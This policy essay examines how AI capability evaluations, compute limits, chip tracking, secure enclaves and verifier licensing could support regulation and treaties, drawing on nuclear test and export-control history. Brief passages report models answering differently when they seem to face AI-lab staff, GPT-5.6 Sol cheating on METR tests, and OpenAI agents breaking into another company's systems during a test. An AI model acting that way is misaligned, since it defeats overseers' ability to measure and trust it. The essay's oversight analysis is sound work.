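The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, defined mainly by training compute, to test them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission has been able to enforce such duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

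The term "state of the art" will not go out of date, because its meaning changes with the field, but this also means that a developer cannot look up what it requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code of practice accompanying the Act is also vague, calling for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means in practice. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

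California legislated on who may audit AI before it had decided what an adequate audit is. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the most powerful developers should have to accept evaluators inside their companies, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

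This order has some logic, since professionals can develop methods that legislators could not write. Accountants work this way, but they also have detailed rules on what a company's accounts must contain, and nothing comparable exists yet for AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the two laws, worries that companies will test models to reassure the public without looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations which test only because a law tells them to are more likely to do the minimum. Both effects seem likely, and companies can meet a vague requirement with less work than a precise one.

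Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with companies or what their reports must include. A brief investigation could therefore satisfy the pledge as well as a thorough one. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would make testing a legal requirement.

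### The case for licensed verifiers

SB 813 draws on a broader idea for keeping tests current. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of it, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar one in 2023. As Scholl summarises it in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government would decide which outcomes are acceptable and license private organisations to verify them. Developers who opt in and are certified would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers directly.

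Verifiers would compete to find better tests, which is attractive to anyone worried about outdated ones. A private organisation could replace a saturated benchmark in weeks, while a legislature might need years. Freedman also hopes to separate the facts about a model from the political choice of what to do about them.

Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks the competition would work against safety. He compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and an agency that refused the top rating could lose the business to a more compliant rival. Like the verifiers, the agencies had government approval, but punishment for bad ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten them. Scholl expects verifiers to similarly provide the minimum the government demands while competing on speed and cost.

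An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer pays a verifier 2 million dollars a year and will leave if the verifier is too strict. The verifier's licence is worth 20 million dollars, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that it will lose the licence because a lax certificate is discovered. Being lax then has an expected cost of 400,000 dollars a year, while being strict costs 2 million. Being strict is cheaper only if the yearly chance of discovery is above 10 per cent.

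Subjective measures make a lenient verifier less likely to be caught. If accused, it can usually point to a defensible test harness, sample or definition that produced the lenient result. Credit rating agencies' judgements could at least be checked against whether people repaid their loans. A dangerous model might cause no visible harm for years, and even if it eventually did, investigators would struggle to show that a competent audit would have predicted it.

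Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That seems too strong, because the government could pay more to verifiers whose methods found problems that others missed, though someone would have to rate the methods. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Developers would then no longer pay their evaluators directly, but they would still control access to their models.

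### Why access is not enough

Evaluators depend on that access. Bauer-Kahan reports that some have said they have to be careful, "because we want them to let us back in". METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest and working conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists gaps in it. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the tested company owns part of their organisation, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. An evaluator could therefore meet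 the standard and still have good reasons to please the company, although these gaps do not show that any evaluator has changed a result.

The standard also makes some problems visible. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five days for Astra and that it received four, so it reduced the scope of its work. Readers of its report can take this into account, which most readers of system cards can't do.

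More time and wider access would help, but they do not determine what counts as evidence, a distinction Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. He argues that auditors mainly need to talk to the staff. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor, says that seating auditors among the people they audit is a recipe for "cultural capture".

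In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies while models are being developed. It says tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from contracts for such work, but its point about timing is sound and applies to any law that checks models only before release.

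OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors would detect reasoning about doing so. All four are claims that something is absent or would be noticed, which are hard to establish even with good access.

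OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI will not confirm this and the logs are incomplete, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. That would warn readers but not establish whether the company had broken a rule.

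Inside access also does not stop models from behaving differently for auditors. Researchers at Transluce, another evaluator, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models answered more cautiously and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote down that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this. Anthropic acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every failure before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

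### Which arrangements specify a measure?

Almost none of these arrangements specifies a test and a score. The closest are Anthropic's twofold acceleration and the EU's use of training compute to decide which models its strictest duties cover.

| Arrangement | What someone checks | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Hacking ability | OpenAI | Words: "many", "hardened" |
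| Anthropic's CB-2 | Ability to replace rare experts | Anthropic | Words, revised in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Acceleration due to AI | Anthropic | A number, with judgement about causes |
| EU AI Act | The developer's testing and safeguards | European Commission | "State of the art" |
| California's two laws | Who may verify and evaluate | State of California | Standards for verifiers; a registry |
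| White House accord | Safety practices | An outside auditor or evaluator | None in common |
| Licensed verifiers (proposal) | Outcomes set by government | Private verifiers | Each verifier's own tests |

The companies had good reasons to define their risk levels in words rather than test scores. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 90 per cent on ExploitBench, Astra's perfect score would have automatically earned it that rating, even if the model had memorised the answers. Because the definition was in words, OpenAI could build a new test within weeks and take the experts' findings into account without amending its policy.

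Because the wording is vague, nobody outside the company can show that it decided wrongly. If OpenAI had concluded on 1 September that Astra was still only High, a critic could have cited the same browser attack, and OpenAI could have answered that one browser is not "many" systems. It could not have given that answer if the definition had used a number instead of "many". This matters little while companies volunteer bad news about their own models, as both did in 2026, but it would matter a great deal if reaching the Critical level triggered a legal ban, because a developer would then have a strong reason to interpret every vague word in its own favour.

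A regulator could use a test score to trigger an investigation and a written definition to decide the outcome. For example, a developer might have to send any model that solved half the tasks on a current hacking test to outside experts. They would have a fixed period to decide whether the model met the definition, and would publish their reasons. The developer could no longer choose whether to have the model assessed against the definition, but it could still dispute the experts' decision. Someone would also have to replace the test whenever most new models solved half its tasks.

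## Are computing power and procedures easier to verify?

Two governments that cannot agree on whether a browser is a "hardened" system might do better to limit something their inspectors can count, such as AI training chips or the computing power used in training. They could also agree on a procedure, such as running a set test on every new model, and check that each side follows it. Either approach would prevent many disputes about how skilled a model is. But the computing power needed to build a dangerous model keeps falling, and inspectors can follow a procedure perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

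### Counting and locating the chips

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to control because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds. Harack and colleagues expect chips to remain a good target however AI changes, because specialised chips far outperform other hardware.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. A state could spread a training run over many small sites that outsiders might never find, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to limit AI development and so has a reason to present verification as feasible, but they openly acknowledge what does not work yet.

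Inspectors could start with existing methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. States that do not want inspectors inside could let others check the chips' location remotely. Servers around the world would send a signal to a chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server.

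The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. A state that extracted the key could fake the replies and move the chip anywhere. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the report notes that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

### Showing what the chips did

The number of chips limits what a state could train, but doesn't show what it has trained. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of its chips' work, and that the verifier confirm as many entries as it can. The state passes if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

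Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit takes 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) seconds of chip time, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 5,000 chips has 43.8 million chip-hours a year, so to rule out a hidden run of that size, the verifier has to confirm how at least 84 per cent of them were used. If the state has ten such data centres and can link them for training, the verifier has to confirm the use of more than 98 per cent of the total.

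The verifier could confirm entries by re-running a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. It could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs.

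Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. It would sit inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

Harack and colleagues also propose putting recording devices on the network cables. Each device reduces the traffic to a short digital fingerprint, which does not reveal the data. Later, the prover brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. Computers there check the data against the fingerprints, test whether the computation broke a rule, and release only the answer.

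These devices can be fairly simple, so the two states could make them together in an older factory. Advanced AI chips are much harder to trust, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

The estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024 and from Harack and colleagues in July 2025.

| Method | What the verifier learns | How soon it could work |
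|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are at declared sites | Immediately, with physical access |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | After better protection against tampering |
| Limits on connections | That groups of chips cannot easily train together | Soon, with minor changes to existing technology |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the register is accurate | After the states build a data centre both trust |
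| Secure processor beside the chip | Whether the chip did the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Recorders on network cables | Whether the prover later reveals the true data | Perhaps months to build; time to install widely unknown |
| New functions inside AI chips | Depends on the design | Several years |

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods in their report need years of research first, and that proving the absence of a large training run looks difficult. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, with a five-year estimate for rules on data centres. But both groups assume that governments want verification enough to pay for it and to let rivals look at their most valuable computers.

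### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Even a compute limit that inspectors can check exactly goes out of date as developers find better algorithms and data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took F₀ operations when the states signed the treaty takes F₀/gᵗ after t years. One that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and about 2.8 × 10²³ if it fell sixfold. At the sixfold rate, a state could build the model the treaty was meant to prevent using less than 3 per cent of the permitted compute.

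Published estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

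In December 2025, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gave a central estimate of sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues calculated it from the following relationship:

C = k ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To keep C constant, ln F must fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, a year.

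The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold fall each year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold fall. Across all three families, and including statistical error, the range runs from no fall, in which case the limit would not go out of date, to a fiftyfold fall.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it identifies the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to estimate how quickly the minimum fell. The median rate is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year, which also draws on other research, is a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

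*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes the number in its title from an average, but the median is probably a better guide because a few extreme values pull the average up. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score ranges from twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The 30,000-fold figure comes from a line that starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less about a week later, and nobody had improved AI algorithms that much in a week. Without Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

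Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It acknowledges that this guess might change for trivial reasons.

The table applies each central estimate to a capability that took 10²⁵ operations, using the 5,000 chips from the earlier example.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range | Compute needed after two years | Time on 5,000 chips |
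|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | None | – | 10²⁵ | 58 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 39 hours |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 10²³ | 14 hours |
| MIRI, overall view | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.5 hours |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out later stages of training, which have become much more important since. The sixfold estimate excludes models that learned from other models' outputs, in order to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. MIRI includes these models because it is asking how little computing power a developer needs to match a capability that someone else has already reached. A treaty limit has to withstand this kind of catching up,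 since a state that wants to cheat will use every shortcut available.

The size of the training run may also matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with the transformers that underlie today's language models. At around 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations tested together give about an eightfold gain. Epoch AI notes that extending the results to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but this is a very long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. If the pattern holds, a treaty limit that kept training runs small would also go out of date more slowly.

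The gains were also uneven. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and one other change accounts for most of the rest. If the negotiators lowered their limit by a fixed factor every year, it would be too strict in years with little progress and too loose after the next breakthrough.

A limit that goes out of date can still slow AI down. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' capability has risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stopped growing. At 0.3 units a year, the 1.05-unit step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years instead of about two.

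### What a limit on training leaves out

A state can make up for a small training run by using more compute when it runs the model. MIRI's analysis compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it. But it needed more compute to run, because it wrote much longer reasoning before answering.

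The author doubts that running costs would deter many people who want to do harm, and cites research in which AI wrote working exploits for about $24 each. A commenter replied that costs matter for the hardest tasks models can currently manage. The two states in the hacking agreement could probably afford both kinds of work. Limits on the connections between chips would not help here, because they are meant to stop training without affecting ordinary use.

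Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. An inspector who counted only the student's training would miss most of the compute used to produce the model. The parties could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but if a state had used outputs obtained over the internet from a foreign model, its own chip records would not cover the teacher's training.

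However, distillation requires a teacher model that someone has already trained. If a worldwide limit stops anyone from building stronger teachers, distillation can spread existing capabilities but does much less to create new ones. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem if only some countries accept the limit, or if the limit takes effect after dangerous models already exist.

### Compute as a first filter

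The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made an influential early case against compute thresholds in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds in their existing form would probably fail to reduce risk.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scher and Thiergart cite, argued the same year that training compute should be used as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of how dangerous they are. The European Union's presumption at 10²⁵ operations works roughly this way.

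This is a good reply as long as the filter catches nearly all the dangerous models. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary round of testing, but nobody may test a dangerous model that falls below the limit. As dangerous abilities come to need less compute, more of these models will fall below it. The parties can lower the limit, but then the verifier has more models to test and more chip-hours to confirm. If they lowered it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations, the share of chip-hours the verifier would have to confirm at the single data centre of 5,000 chips would rise from 84 to 98 per cent.

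They may also have to count more kinds of chips. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A treaty could leave these cards out at first to save effort, but MIRI expects that states will have to change what counts as AI hardware as algorithms improve.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Even a good filter only identifies which models to examine, so the states still need a way to test those models without revealing the models or the test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this two-sided protection "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

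Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which creates a sealed area, or secure enclave, whose contents are hidden from everyone outside, including the owner of the computer. The hardware also signs a record of the software running in the enclave, so both sides can check that software before they send in anything secret.

In the hacking agreement, the prover would first deposit a digital fingerprint of its declared model. Both states would read and approve the program that runs the test. The prover would then send its encrypted model into the enclave, and the verifier would send its encrypted test networks. The program would check the model against the fingerprint, run the test, release the score and delete everything else. If the prover sent in a weaker model, the fingerprint would not match. The verifier would also need to check that the declared model was the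 one that came out of training or the one the prover uses.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested such an enclave in 2024 with the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. A researcher wrote the test program using fake versions of the model and the questions, and the institute and Anthropic then reviewed and approved the code. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud and sent the result only to the researcher.

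The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, so most of the time went on reaching agreement. But the pilot was very small. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

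Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the pilot as a test on private data and says the approach could be applied at scale today. That goes further than the evidence. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the material was public and that the pilot did not reach its main goal of protecting real secrets on both sides.

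OpenMined says it has since reached that goal. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Singapore's AI safety institute used OpenMined's software to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. According to OpenMined, the testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that define it), and Google could not see the questions or answers. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

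Commercial secrets are easier to protect than state secrets. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against assuming it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Confidential computing also depends on trusting the hardware that signs the record. In the pilot, services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the signatures, and the Chinese government would probably not accept that arrangement for a military model. This is another reason for the two states to build a neutral data centre together.

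### Was it the right test?

A signed result proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was good. If the verifier had run the outdated hacking test in an enclave, nobody could have disputed the scores, but the verifier would still have banned the harmless programming assistant and allowed the dangerous specialist.

Scher and Thiergart similarly think that evaluations in general may still be unable to verify many important properties, even with perfect security and proof that the right model is being tested, because the science of testing is young. According to MIRI's 2026 summary, AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

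Secrecy can also hide problems with the test. If an enclave had released only a score for GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody outside would have known about the cheating that made METR distrust its own results. The parties could put an AI judge inside the enclave to look for cheating, but they would have to agree on the judge and its definition of cheating.

Harack suggests that developers could use confidential computing to show that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge, or that their models will not lie to customers and regulators. To check the first claim, somebody would have to decide which knowledge is dangerous and write a program that recognises it. The second claim is a prediction about future behaviour, and passing tests cannot fully establish it, however many are run.

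An enclave also cannot show that the declared model is the best one the state has. Chip records can help, because the number of unexplained chip-hours limits how much compute could have gone into a hidden model. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which can reveal information that no register contains.

| What the states verify | What they can settle | What remains open |
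|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many are at declared sites | Which chips should count, and whether others are hidden |
| Training compute | Whether the records leave room for a forbidden run | How much compute is dangerous |
| A confidential test | The declared model's score on the agreed test | Whether the test, harness and limit suit the danger |

For the hacking agreement, it would make sense to use all three. The states would count chips, use a low compute limit to decide which models to examine, and run the hundred networks in an enclave. They would have to agree on the compute limit, the harness and the score of forty during the negotiations. A state with a bad result could then no longer blame the harness, because it had approved it, but it could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the test had gone out of date.

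## Can a standard be updated and still bind?

The two states could answer that complaint by agreeing to update the hacking test as models and networks change. But a state accepts a limit partly because it knows what the limit will require. If its rival could change the test at will, a model that complied in March might break the treaty in April. And if a state could loosen the test for its own models, the limit would not restrain it at all. Outsiders have the same problem with Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company revises often.

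A fixed standard goes out of date, and a standard that one party can change freely gives the other no assurance. The parties therefore have to fix some parts of the standard and allow other parts to change. Governments faced this problem long before modern AI, when they set limits on nuclear tests and computer exports.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a political choice. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the limit to the two leaders, and that he expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the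 head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

A kiloton is a unit of energy, so its meaning does not change as a test score's can. But neither state could measure the other's explosions directly. Each had to infer the yield from seismic waves, using a relationship of this form:

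m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that seismologists estimate from explosions of known yield. The constants depend on the rock. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published values for the main test site of each country:

Semipalatinsk (Soviet Union): m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

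Nevada (United States): m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

If a station records a magnitude of 6.1, the Semipalatinsk constants give a log₁₀ Y of (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.2, which is a yield of 158 kilotons. The Nevada constants give a log₁₀ Y of 2.69, which is 491 kilotons. The constants differ because the unusually hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it well. An analyst who applied the Nevada constants to this Soviet test would estimate about three times its actual yield.

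The United States had derived its constants from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. It had known since the mid-1960s that these constants did not work everywhere, because an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska had looked like 300 kilotons. In 1977 a scientific panel of the Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and the right one for Semipalatinsk at 0.45.

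The table shows what each choice implies for a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.1. The three middle rows are calculated by subtracting the correction from the magnitude and then applying Evernden and Marsh's formula for Nevada, log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95.

| Conversion | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada constants from Khalturin and colleagues | 491 kilotons |
| Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula, no correction | 473 kilotons |
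| The same, with the official correction of 0.2 | 266 kilotons |
| The same, with a correction of 0.45 | 130 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk constants from Khalturin and colleagues | 158 kilotons |

### From a correction to an accusation

From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found little support for the charge. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and about as many American tests did when analysts applied the same methods to them. This would be expected if both states tested up to the limit, because random error should put the estimates for about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons slightly too high.

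Van der Vink and Paine reach the same conclusion, but van der Vink directed the congressional study, so the two accounts are not independent. Evernden and Marsh provide better support. They also estimated yields from surface waves, which the hot rock hardly affects, and found no need to assume that the Soviets had cheated. Their estimates for the five largest tests still averaged about 175 kilotons, but they expected seismological details to explain the excess. The treaty papers also allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, in what officials called the "whoops" clause.

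The negotiators had foreseen the calibration problem. The treaty's original protocol required each state to reveal the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after both had ratified the treaty. The US Senate held back partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Their doubt therefore helped delay the data that would have reduced it, and the states did not exchange the data until June 1988.

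The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. CORRTEX also has errors, since a one-metre mistake in the distance changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. CORRTEX, the method the United States had proposed, put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to violate the 150-kiloton limit. Soviet seismic stations, whose readings American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, put it at 140 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test had complied.

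The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification in December 1990. The new protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) defines a test site as a specified geographical area, and its verification measures include seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle had been political, because two administrations did not want further limits on testing and found the uncertainty useful. Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban, but they quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy.

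The limit of 150 kilotons stayed the same. The dispute was about the conversion from magnitude to yield, which the United States chose alone and kept partly secret. The two governments could have avoided much of the dispute by calibrating the sites in the first year and letting a joint panel calculate the constants. In the hacking agreement, the states could similarly keep the limit and revise only how the verifier converts a test result into a level of skill. However, seismologists could check their conversion against explosions of known energy, and nobody has an equally independent measurement of hacking ability. Trial attacks on real networks come closest, but the networks change every year.

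### A computer threshold that kept rising

By contrast, American export controls changed the threshold itself. From the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to certain countries. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into tiers, with lower thresholds for Tier 3 than for Tier 2. The values below belong to different provisions, so they do not form a single series.

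| Date | Provision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | Licence exception, Tier 2 countries | 10,000 to 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 1999 | Licence exception, Tier 3 countries | 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS |
| March 2001 | Reports after shipment | Required only above 85,000 MTOPS |
| December 2003 | General control level | 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | General control level | New metric, 0.75 weighted teraflops |
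| After December 2009 | General control level | Raised again |

The figures for 1999 come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), and the reporting level comes from *High Performance Computer Export*. The nearly sevenfold increase of 2003 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). That increase followed a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls. A later Wassenaar decision led to the last increase, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

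By 2006 both the threshold and the unit it was measured in had become problems. The old formula gave credit for operations on short numbers, which inflated the ratings of some chips more than others. The new one, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts operations on long, precise numbers, which matter for scientific computing. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the change treated competing chip designs equally and targeted the high-end machines that mattered most for national security. No single factor could convert every computer's old rating into a new one, because the inflation had varied between designs. The new formula would be a poor guide to AI chips, which do most of their work on short numbers.

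Congress had tried to restrain these changes without preventing them. Under a 1998 law, the president had to send Congress a report justifying a new level, and some changes could not take effect until 60 days after the report. In February 2006, President George W. Bush wrote to Congress that his report met the law's requirements. Four months later, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), from Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the report did not fully address them. The new metric was already in force by then, so the reporting requirement had exposed a weak justification but had not stopped the change.

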